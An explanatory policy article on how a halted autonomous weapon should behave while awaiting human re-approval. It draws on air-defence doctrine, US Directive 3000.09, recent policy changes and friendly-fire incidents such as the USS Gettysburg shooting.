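# What an autonomous weapon should do while it waits for human re-approval

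## What can a halted weapon do while it waits for a person?

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) counts land mines and missile-interception systems that have existed for decades as autonomous weapons. Occasionally such a weapon behaves unexpectedly, and its crew or a built-in safeguard stops it from attacking until a person has investigated. If it kept firing during the investigation, it might kill friendly forces or civilians, but if it holds fire, it may let an attack through.

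Suppose a warship under missile attack has its automatic defences switched on. The system fires at a track, which is an object a sensor is following, along with its estimated position, speed and identity. Seconds later, someone radios that the track was a friendly aircraft, and an officer stops the system. Other tracks are still closing on the ship. Some could be missiles and others aircraft flying home, and the officer has lost confidence in the system that would normally tell them apart.

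Something similar happened in the Red Sea in December 2024. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the US Navy's investigation, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly fighter jets, hit one, narrowly missed the other and targeted a third without firing. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), traces the misidentification to limited joint training, a lack of forceful challenge among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. Because the crew made these decisions rather than an automatic mode, the case is evidence of how slowly people can act once identification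 has broken down, not of how a halted machine would behave.

### Degrees of autonomy

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited one comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, once a person has activated it, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Engaging a target means carrying out the whole sequence from choosing the target to the weapon's effect on it.

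A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still do other tasks by itself, such as finding and identifying candidate targets, timing the shot and homing in. The directive defines a group narrowly, so an operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not enemy tanks in general.

An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon. It selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, even after a failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on many warships is the standard example. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and checks for a kill on its own. It provides point defence, which protects one ship, unit or site rather than a wide area, and it engages threats that have got past the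 ship's other weapons.

The same drone can fall into different categories at different times, depending on its orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as operator-supervised, but its chief executive described in 2023 a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on every engagement. During a halt, a commander can therefore move a weapon into a more restricted category by changing its orders, without modifying the hardware.

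People still disagree about what counts as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood describe an older British definition that reserved the word for systems that can understand higher-level intent, a standard no close-in gun would meet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. No revised text had appeared in public by early December, so the directive's 2023 wording is still the one to work with.

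### The halt and what follows it

A halt suspends a weapon's authority to start new engagements. A person or a safeguard imposes it after an anomaly, and it lasts until a person lifts it. Re-approval is that person's decision to let the weapon resume, in full or within narrower limits. The fallback is what the weapon does between the halt and re-approval.

The anomaly need not be a real fault. The Department of Defense defines failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, and lists causes including coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. When the halt begins, the crew will often not know which cause applies. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US Navy A-6 that was towing a practice target, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship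 Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that suspicion fell first on a mechanical fault in the gun and only later on human error. The cause matters for the fallback because a radar fault makes every option that relies on the radar suspect, while a gun that was given a wrong command may be working properly. Since decoys and jamming can produce an anomaly, an enemy who learns what triggers a halt can try to cause one.

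Losing contact with the operator is different from halting for re-approval, although both can happen at once. Some weapons get more freedom when the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes systems with autonomous functions designed to keep them useful when jamming cuts the link. A designer who wants a halt to stay in force after the link fails has to make sure that these functions do not override it.

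### Six fallbacks, from least to most restrained

Strictly, a halted weapon has no authority to start anything. But a fallback can leave it a small, exactly described part of its old authority if a person approved the exception beforehand. This is why some options on the list include some shooting.

| Fallback | What the weapon still senses | What it may still shoot | Can a person undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
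| Continue within narrower limits | Everything it sensed before | Targets inside a reduced zone or class, or only those that a person approves one by one | Yes, at once, though not the shots already fired |
| Self-defence only | Everything it sensed before | Only what it classifies as attacking it or what it protects | Yes, at once, though not the shots already fired |
| Hold fire while tracking | Everything it sensed before | Nothing | Yes, while the threat is still far enough away to stop |
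| Loiter | The area around its holding position | Nothing, unless a separate rule permits self-defence | Yes, until fuel or battery runs low |
| Return | Enough to navigate; it loses sight of the target area | As for loitering | In part: it can turn round, but arrives late and with less fuel |
| Abort | Nothing, once it has shut down or destroyed itself | Nothing | No, unless it came down intact |

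A crew might narrow a gun's limits by confining it to one sector of the sky, or to objects above a certain speed. It might also insist on approving each target, which makes an operator-supervised weapon semi-autonomous until the halt ends. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems in general, ties the degree of narrowing to the severity of the warning. A breach of a hard threshold tightens the permitted actions, persistent breaches bring in a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires human authorisation before the system commits to an action. This scheme suits machines that drift gradually out of their safe range better than it suits weapons, because a single shot at a friendly aircraft may justify going straight to requiring human authorisation.

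Self-defence-only mode resembles weapons hold, the standing air-defence rule that permits fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The weapon must still tell attackers from everything else, and an automatic weapon does this with the same sensors and software that have just come into question. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, a friendly jet was labelled an anti-ship cruise missile, so a self-defence rule that relied on that label would have permitted the shot.

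A weapon that holds fire while tracking keeps its radar on and its aim current, so that one command can release it to fire. The name can cause confusion, because in air defence "hold fire" is also an emergency order that covers missiles already in flight, which the crew must destroy if it can. A halt by itself stops only new engagements, so somebody has to decide separately about a missile already on its way. US policy requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement as its commanders intended to end it or get fresh input from the operator.

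Loitering, returning and aborting determine where a weapon goes, so they apply mostly to weapons that move, such as drones, uncrewed boats and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. Narrowing the weapon's limits, allowing only self-defence and holding fire determine what it may shoot. A halted drone needs rules for both movement and shooting, so it might loiter and hold fire, or fly home with permission to defend itself. A gun bolted to a ship's deck needs rules only for shooting. The table ranks the movement options by how much of the mission each gives up, not by how safe each is. For example, a munition that aborts by destroying itself over a town still drops debris on the town.

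### Why stopping is not neutral

Designers of civilian machines can usually find a state in which the machine does little harm, and have it enter that state when something breaks. For automated cars, *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may pull on to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor may stop where it is. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that work around people, similarly has the robot secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait.

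Much of that sequence would suit a weapon, but the withdrawal would not, at least for air defence. A missile battery guarding an airfield has no safe position to go to, because the danger is to the airfield, which is left exposed if the battery stops operating. Aircraft have a different problem because they cannot stop in the air. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1* calls for "continued safe flight and landing", meaning that the aircraft must still be able to fly under control and land after any failure that is not extremely improbable.

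Engineers have two terms for this contrast. A system is fail-safe if a fault leads to a harmless state, as when a lift's brakes clamp on after the cable breaks. It is fail-operational if a fault leaves the essential function running. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* describes a system that can still complete an automatic landing after a failure below a set height, the alert height. If the failure happens above that height, pilots have time to break off the approach and climb away, so they do. Below it, finishing the landing is safer than abandoning it, so the right response to the same fault depends on how much time is left.

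A weapon that holds its fire cannot harm the friendly pilot it might have shot, but it also stops protecting the people behind it, which is safe only if no attack is coming. The Department of Defense's definition of failure accounts for this. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and "never engaging targets" does not count as a solution.

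The usual example is USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at it, and 37 sailors died. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew had put the ship's Phalanx gun on standby about a minute before the first missile hit. In that state the gun searched for targets but was not set to engage them automatically, which is close to holding fire while tracking. According to the same article, the gun might have countered both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had also turned side-on, but there is no sign that it ever detected them, and they may have come in along the edge of its blind zone. In the Red Sea, USS Gravely's Phalanx destroyed a Houthi cruise missile that had got through the destroyer's outer defences, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.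 If that gun had been halted and holding fire, the ship would have had very little left to stop the missile with.

A fail-operational defence would avoid the dilemma by having something else take over while the suspect weapon waits. The substitute must not share the same fault, which is harder to ensure than adding a second launcher. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Whether or not that is right legally, it makes sense for a halt to treat the software that way. If the fault is in software that feeds several launchers, halting only the one that fired leaves the others acting on the same bad track.

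### Three clocks

The choice of fallback depends on three overlapping periods of different lengths. The first is the time budget, the seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which the defence can still stop it. Each new track starts another time budget. The second is the time a person needs to rule on re-approval, including noticing the halt, finding out what happened and giving the order. The third is how long the weapon's remaining fuel or battery will last.

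Holding fire does little harm if the decision comes before the time budget runs out, because a person is back in charge while the attacker can still be stopped. Otherwise, holding fire amounts to accepting the hit. Whoever wrote the fallback made that choice, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about this particular attack.

The Iraqi jet that attacked the Stark turned towards the ship at 21:05, fired its first missile at 21:07 and scored its first hit at 21:09, with the second less than a minute later. A delay as long as the one on the night of the Gettysburg shooting would have lasted longer than the flight of both missiles. The comparison is rough, since the ships, the weapons and the kind of decision all differ, but a crew seems unlikely to have time for a full inquiry into a suspect weapon during such an attack. It might have time to decide whether the gun may fire at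 one particular track, which is quicker to settle than whether the gun is sound and doesn't require lifting the halt.

The endurance clock hardly matters for a ship's gun, which draws its power from the ship. For a small loitering munition, it may be the shortest of the three clocks. When the battery runs out, the munition comes down somewhere, whether or not anyone has answered. A loitering fallback therefore always needs a return or an abort to follow it, and if the plan is to return, the weapon has to start back while it still has enough charge to get there.

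## How do air-defence forces already grade restraint?

Air-defence crews often have limited authority to fire, because friendly and civilian aircraft use the same sky as the enemy. US forces limit fire in two ways. A weapons control status is a standing rule about which kinds of target a unit may shoot in a particular area for a particular time. A fire control order is a command about one target, which a commander sends by voice or data link during the fight. Several of the fallbacks open to a halted weapon closely resemble one of these statuses or orders.

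### The standing status

The US Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes three weapons control statuses and takes most of its definitions from joint doctrine, the manuals that all the US services share. Under weapons free, the least restrictive status, a unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to.

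A crew may shoot at an aircraft nobody can identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. Under weapons hold, they must also leave known enemies alone unless those enemies are attacking. A commander might order hold when friendly fighters are dealing with the enemy aircraft, or when so many friendly aircraft are returning that misidentifying one could be disastrous.

The U.S. Army's broader air-defence manual (2020) lets a commander set a status for a type of weapon, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft. A battery could therefore be on weapons hold for aeroplanes and weapons free for ballistic missiles, whose flight path is distinctive. The Army's counter-drone manual (2023) likewise lets a brigade's staff set separate statuses for drones, helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. (The Army published a new edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP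 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025).) A halted weapon that continued within narrower limits would be under a similar arrangement.

### Orders about a single target

Fire control orders apply regardless of the weapons control status, according to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*. The order "engage" authorises an attack on a designated target. Several other orders stop or prevent an attack, and they differ mainly in what happens to a missile already in the air.

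Hold fire is an emergency order that covers missiles in flight as well as new shots, and it mainly protects friendly or neutral aircraft. The crew must divert or destroy a missile only if that is technically possible, and often it isn't. For example, a shoulder-fired Stinger homes in on its target by itself after launch, and the soldier who fired it cannot call it back.

Cease engagement and cease fire orders do not stop a missile already in flight. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual treats them as one order, under which a unit stops the firing sequence against the target, may keep tracking it, and lets missiles in flight continue to intercept. The Army's techniques manual lists them separately. There, cease fire tells a unit to keep tracking the target without firing at it, while cease engagement tells it to break off a firing sequence that has already begun. The usual reason for a cease fire is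 to keep two units from shooting at the same target. A commander who orders one on learning that the target is friendly has therefore chosen the wrong order, because it prevents a second shot but the missile already in flight may still kill the pilot.

Patriot and THAAD, two Army missile systems that can engage automatically, have an order called "engage hold". It prevents the system from automatically engaging one specified target, but any missile already in flight continues. Crews use it mostly to avoid starting a redundant second engagement before the first has finished. Under another order, "cover", a unit gets ready to shoot a target without shooting it, and reports when it is tracking and ready to fire. A weapon that holds fire while tracking is in almost the same position as a unit under a cover order.

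The order closest to a halt is stop fire, which concerns the weapon rather than the target, unlike the other orders. Anyone in the fire unit who notices an unsafe condition inside the unit can give it, and it interrupts the engagement sequence until the crew has corrected the condition. This works well for a fault the crew can see, such as damage to a launcher, because they can also see when they have fixed it. Misidentification is harder to correct, because the radar may appear to work perfectly and the crew cannot tell whether the next identification will be right. The definition of stop fire also does not require separate approval before the crew resumes, and that approval is the main thing a halt adds.

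### Three tracks and one interceptor

Suppose a missile battery on weapons tight is watching three tracks: an aircraft that the responsible commander has identified as hostile, an aircraft that nobody has identified, and a missile heading for the battery itself. The battery has already launched an interceptor at the hostile aircraft.

As things stand, the battery may launch a second interceptor at the hostile aircraft if the first misses. It must leave the unknown aircraft alone unless that aircraft attacks or someone identifies it as hostile. The battery may fire at the missile.

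If the commander relaxes the status to weapons free, the only change is that the battery may now shoot the unknown aircraft. If the commander tightens it to weapons hold, the battery may no longer fire at the hostile aircraft unless that aircraft attacks or a higher authority orders the shot. It may still fire at the missile in self-defence. The interceptor already in the air keeps flying, because a status sets the conditions for engaging targets and none of the three definitions provides for recalling an interceptor.

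Headquarters then reports that the "hostile" aircraft is friendly. Changing the status won't save it, so somebody has to order hold fire against that track, and the crew then tries to destroy or divert the interceptor. The order doesn't affect the other two tracks. The table lists each possibility, with every order directed at the supposedly hostile aircraft.

| Status or order | Hostile aircraft | Unknown aircraft | Incoming missile | Interceptor in the air |
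| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May fire | Flies on |
| Weapons tight | May fire | No, unless it attacks or someone identifies it as hostile | May fire | Flies on |
| Weapons hold | No, unless it attacks or higher authority orders the shot | No, unless it attacks or higher authority orders the shot | May fire in self-defence | Flies on |
| Hold fire | No | As the status allows | As the status allows | Crew diverts or destroys it if possible |
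| Cease engagement or cease fire | No new shot; may keep tracking | As the status allows | As the status allows | Flies on and may hit |
| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD) | No automatic engagement | As the status allows | As the status allows | Flies on and may hit |

In every row, the battery may fire at the incoming missile. Only an order about that particular track can prevent the shot, and giving that order requires somebody to suspect in time that the missile is really something else.

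### Who tightens and relaxes the rules

The joint force commander, who directs all the services in a theatre of war, approves the rules of engagement. The area air defence commander then declares the weapons control status, or delegates that power to commanders of regions and sectors. Permission for individual shots is separate. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), commanders at sector level or above decide whether to engage enemy aircraft, missile units decide on ballistic missiles, and the lowest-level short-range units decide on cruise missiles and drones. Broadly, the less time there is to stop a threat, the lower the rank of the person who decides. The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

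The Joint Chiefs of Staff also split the decision to shoot into three powers. Identification authority is the power to label a track as friendly, hostile or something else. Commit authority is the power to have a unit prepare an attack, for instance by tracking and targeting an aircraft. Engagement authority is the power to approve the attack, which remains a separate decision even when the same unit holds both commit and engagement authority. Someone re-approving a halted weapon could restore these powers one at a time. They could let it track and aim well before letting it fire, and check in the meantime whether its labels match what other sensors show.

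Headquarters can also choose how closely to supervise a unit. Under centralised control, the unit must ask permission to engage each track, which reduces the risk of shooting friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, so the unit can fire as soon as an enemy comes within range. Centralised control resembles a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator picks every target. Decentralised control resembles an operator-supervised weapon, except that headquarters supervises a crew rather than a machine.

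Commanders relax the rules when they fear a missed attacker more than a mistaken shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of many aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to stop a single "leaker" from getting through. The U.S. Army describes a similar trade-off for drones. Delegating the decision to lower ranks gets a quicker response, but many friendly drones carry no electronic means of identifying themselves and look like the enemy's. Policy on drones has lately moved towards speed. In December 2025 the US Secretary of War signed guidance that replaced about ten older memoranda on drones over bases at home. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, commanders on the ground now "have the discretion to defend our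 airspace". (The Department of War is the current name of the Department of Defense.)

The area air defence commander sets a baseline air-raid warning of white, yellow or red, meaning that an attack is improbable, probable or imminent. Subordinate commanders may raise the warning for their own area but not lower it. Halts on an autonomous weapon could work the same way: a junior operator who sees something wrong could impose one at once, but only a named, more senior person could lift it.

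### When a unit loses contact

When a unit loses voice, data link and chat with its headquarters, it begins what the U.S. Army calls autonomous operations, meaning that the crew works alone, not that a machine chooses the targets. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for its fire under the rules and status already in force. According to the Army's techniques manual, those rules normally stay in force until contact returns, and any change headquarters had already scheduled still happens on time. For example, if the plan moves a sector from weapons tight to weapons free at 18:00, a battery that lost contact at 17:30 still goes to weapons free at 18:00, even if headquarters has since cancelled the change.

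Losing contact therefore changes who decides whether to fire, but not the status. If the battery in the example had been under centralised control, it would have needed permission to fire at the hostile aircraft. Once it is cut off, its own commander decides. Under weapons tight, the battery still may not fire at the unknown aircraft and may still shoot the missile. If it had been on weapons hold, it could fire only in self-defence once cut off, because no higher authority could order a shot.

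The battery commander also has less information for these decisions. Army units use data links to exchange tracks with the other services, so a unit that loses those links loses their radar pictures as well as its orders. The U.S. Army therefore has units plan four ways of communicating (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), with backups that do not depend on the main one. It also holds a commander who is cut off responsible for "actions or inactions", so having held fire does not excuse the commander if an attack succeeds.

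A halted weapon that has lost its link could follow most of this procedure, but the rule about scheduled changes is dangerous for it. Suppose a crew halts a weapon at 17:50 because the weapon fired at a friendly aircraft, and at 18:00 the sector goes to weapons free as planned. A human crew would be unlikely to treat the scheduled change as permission to switch the weapon back on, but software might, unless a designer has made the halt override any scheduled change.

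### Why self-defence survives every status

The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that unit commanders always have the "right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Commanders should try to calm the situation first if there is time, and use only as much force as a decisive response requires. In the U.S. Army's techniques manual, self-defence takes precedence over any other rule that normally governs engagements.

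The military manuals give little justification for this right, but the practical case for it is strong. A commander declares weapons hold for a whole area, perhaps hours ahead, and cannot foresee that a missile will head for a particular battery. Asking for permission to fire could use up all the time the crew has to respond. Without the exception, crews would also have to choose between obeying and surviving, and headquarters could not be confident that they would obey.

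The rules are less clear about whom the right of self-defence covers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include other US forces nearby and anyone else identified in the mission's rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the authority of doctrine, cautions that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the operation's special instructions. If the missile in the example were heading for an allied airfield 20 kilometres away, a battery under weapons tight could shoot it down as an identified hostile target. Under weapons hold, its right to fire would depend on whether the mission's rules covered the airfield. If the battery's whole purpose is to protect that airfield, someone needs to settle this in writing before the battery is halted. The legal definition of self-defence is a separate question.

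### When software applies the ladder

Weapons hold and a self-defence-only fallback permit nearly the same shots, but weapons hold was written for crews, who can decline a permitted shot if they doubt what the screen shows. They might notice that a reported missile is flying rather slowly, remember that friendly jets are due back, or distrust a radar that was faulty an hour ago. For an automatic weapon, the same permission works as an order to fire at any track that meets the conditions, unless a designer builds in a similar check.

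Crews don't always use their chance to question the system. In 2003 an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet in what it believed was self-defence, after its system labelled the jet as an incoming missile. Human review helps only if the crew has time to question the label and other information to check it against.

Another difficulty is that the ladder depends on words like "hostile", which software has to turn into tests. The U.S. Army's examples of reasons to declare an aircraft hostile include that it has begun an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to give the right friendly identification code. If the unknown aircraft in the example has a broken transponder, it gives no code. A commander can weigh that against its route and speed, but software that treated the missing code as sufficient would label the aircraft hostile, and the battery could then shoot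 it under weapons tight. Most of the difference between tight and free would disappear, although the status board would still show "tight".

Some systems, including Patriot and the Navy's Aegis warships, already label tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this can save time and effort when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy. Another shortcut, formation assessment, gives one aircraft's label to others flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association". If that aircraft's label is wrong, the mistake spreads to the whole formation. After an anomaly, then, somebody has to correct the bad track and also find and withdraw every label the system copied from it.

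Tightening the status doesn't fix any of this, because the status determines which labels permit a shot and doesn't affect whether the labels are right. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, even weapons hold would have allowed a crew to fire in self-defence at the friendly jet that was labelled a missile. Crews also have the least time to check a label when they are defending themselves.

Ballistic missiles may be a partial exception, since the U.S. Army bases its rules for them on their trajectory, which aircraft don't share. After a system misidentifies an aircraft, it could make sense to leave automatic self-defence on against ballistic missiles and require a person's approval for everything else. Separate statuses for separate threats already allow this. Leaving it on would be a bad choice if the radar was at fault, since a radar that measures paths wrongly could make other objects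 look ballistic.

Automatic systems also change what a person has to do to prevent a mistake. In automatic mode, the system engages every track that fits the rules unless someone blocks it with an engage hold. A weapon that is halted and holding fire engages a track only if a person releases it. In the example, a supervisor in automatic mode has to spot the friendly aircraft among the three tracks and block it in time, and the likely victim of a delay is the friendly pilot. The supervisor of a halted battery has to spot the missile and order "engage" in time to protect the battery's own crew, who are the likely victims if the order comes too late. In a raid of thirty missiles, that supervisor would have to make thirty such releases, unless they could release several tracks at once.

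## What do policy and law require when a weapon cannot get an answer?

The US military's closest thing to a rule about waiting is one sentence in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as its commander and operator intended must either end it or get more input from its operator before continuing. The Department of Defense included this rule in the original directive in November 2012 and reworded it in the January 2023 reissue. The 2012 directive had a separate rule for some weapons that lose contact with their operators.

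| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits the engagement must stay within | The intended timeframe | The intended timeframe and geographic area, and other relevant constraints |
| What a weapon must do if it can't | End the engagement, or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing |
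| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected | No separate rule |

### From "seek" to "obtain"

Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition to find and attack enemy radar vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square over the next half-hour. After twelve minutes it begins attacking a vehicle, which then drives out of the square. The 2012 sentence would not have stopped the munition, because it still has eighteen minutes left. Under the 2023 sentence, it must break off the attack or get its operator's approval to continue. Human Rights Watch, which criticises much of the directive, welcomes the added limits.

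For a weapon that can't get an answer, the change from "seek" to "obtain" may matter more. A designer could have read the 2012 sentence as requiring only that the munition send a request, even if nobody replied. "Obtain" rules out that reading because the input has to arrive. The 2023 text also drops the word "human", but it defines an operator as a person, so software cannot supply the answer.

It is unclear whether the drafters meant "obtain" to be stricter. A Department of Defense official described the whole revision as "a clarification, not a major change." Another change loosened the same rule. Under the 2012 policy, testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons ended engagements or sought input when they should. Since 2023 those measures need only provide "sufficient confidence" of it, a phrase that Human Rights Watch considers weaker. A weapon that very occasionally carried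 on without an answer might therefore still comply.

### The rule for lost communications

The 2012 rule on lost communications applied to semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms such as drones. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and designers had to make sure they would not start selecting their own if the communications link weakened or failed.

The rule did allow the drone to go on attacking targets that its operator had already picked. Suppose an operator selects three trucks, the drone hits a bus instead of the first truck, the operator halts it, and enemy jamming then cuts the link. The 2012 rule would have kept the drone from choosing a fourth vehicle, but it had no provision for cancelling the earlier selections, so it would not have stopped the drone from attacking whatever it took to be the second and third trucks. A halt has to withdraw those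 selections, and the drone has to store the withdrawal on board so that it still applies when the link is jammed.

The 2023 directive drops the lost-communications rule, although this probably changes less than it seems to. A weapon intended to choose its own targets once it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval from senior officials unless it falls under an exemption, mainly for local defence. The 2012 directive had much the same effect, because a semi-autonomous weapon that broke the rule lost its exemption from senior approval. The difference is that the 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the modes their designers intended, whereas the 2012 rule required a design that prevented the drone from selecting targets after a lost link, including by accident.

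Neither directive has an equivalent rule for fully autonomous weapons. These weapons don't need a communications link to choose targets, and some drones are built to keep operating without one.

### Between the request and the answer

The loitering munition sends its request at minute twelve, and its operator, who is busy with something else, replies at minute sixteen. During those four minutes, the munition may not continue its attack on the vehicle that left the square. The directive does not specify what it should do instead, and its wording would permit the munition to follow the vehicle, circle, fly home or begin a new attack on a different radar vehicle still inside the square. The 2012 rule on lost communications had a similar gap, since it limited what a drone could attack but did not specify where it should go.

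The directive requires less than a halt, because its rule stops only the engagement that has gone outside its limits. The rule would not take effect if an engagement stayed within its limits of time and place but was still a disaster, as when a system labels a friendly jet as a missile and shoots it down where and when the crew expected to shoot down missiles.

The rule implies that if the weapon needs input to continue an engagement and none comes, it must stop. That suits the loitering munition, because the radar vehicle will probably still be nearby in an hour, but it suits a ship's gun much less well. Suppose a crew has confined the gun to a sector of sky because friendly helicopters are flying outside it, and an incoming missile leaves the sector while the gun is firing at it. The gun stops firing and requests input, and the missile arrives before anyone can reply.

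The directive's definition of failure, however, does not count "never engaging targets" as minimising failure. Human Rights Watch objects to that clause, arguing that never engaging might be the right outcome for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The ship's gun is a poor example of either, because it shoots at missiles while a crew watches, and Human Rights Watch accepts that lighter rules for local defence "may be legitimate". Its argument is much stronger for a halted drone hunting soldiers, because the drone's failure to fire endangers only troops who were counting on its support.

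One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive incorporates, comes close to addressing the wait. It requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." A gun that disengages can hold fire while it keeps tracking, but a deactivated gun may need time to start up again. The principle gives no guidance on choosing between the two.

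The 2023 directive also requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions operators need to perform "and which actions the system will perform." During a halt, this would let the officer see whether the gun is waiting for a command or about to defend the ship by itself. A crew that wrongly believes the gun will fire in self-defence may wait too long to fire by hand.

### Who would check a fallback

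The directive's testing requirements affect fallbacks even though it has no rule about waiting. It calls a system's status its "operating state" and a table of how the system can move between states a "state transition matrix". For example, the matrix for a ship's gun might let the gun switch from automatic fire to holding fire by itself, but return to automatic fire only on a person's command. Such a table could specify most of what a halt requires.

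After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order further tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the matrix of states may require testing the whole system again. A fallback added after an accident will therefore usually take longer to reach crews than one built in from the start. Commanders can't improvise a new mode in the meantime, because they must use weapons consistently with their design, testing and training. They can still order a crew to use an existing mode, such as standby or approving each shot.

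Three senior officials review new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them. In the first review, they verify that the design will end an engagement or obtain human input when it should. In the second, they verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which affects how long a software fault halts the weapon. The requirements for these reviews don't cover what the weapon does while it waits.

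Many weapons never go through this review. Most close-in defences for ships and bases are exempt, although the rule on ending engagements still applies to them, and a slow answer does the most harm with these weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strictly reviewers apply the rule or whether they have ever rejected a design for breaking it.

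### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but there is still no public revised text to compare with the 2012 and 2023 versions.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would have to contain. It requires AI for national security to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A halt is one such action. The definition assumes that somebody is in a position to take corrective action, but that assumption fails when a weapon sends a request and nobody replies. CSIS points out that the requirement applies to the AI systems themselves as well as to the munitions they direct, which supports its case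 for treating targeting software as a weapon.

The memorandum also limits who can impose a halt. The military must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. If a manufacturer discovered that its software was labelling friendly jets as missiles, it could not switch the software off across the fleet on its own. It would have to persuade the military to do so, and the weapons would keep firing until it succeeded.

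The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update could radically change the American approach. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgement. Shorter testing would make fallbacks harder to check, because they matter only in rare conditions that a short test programme may never produce.

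A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the text, which allows weapons that engage targets without further operator input and requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the update did require a person to decide on each engagement, every engagement would depend on getting an answer in time, and the directive would need a rule for what a weapon does without one even more than it does now.

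### The Senate's version

Congress has been considering a law that would go further than the directive. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." It would also write the existing review process into law, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

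The draft's requirements are more specific than the directive's. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data, keep records of how it selected targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

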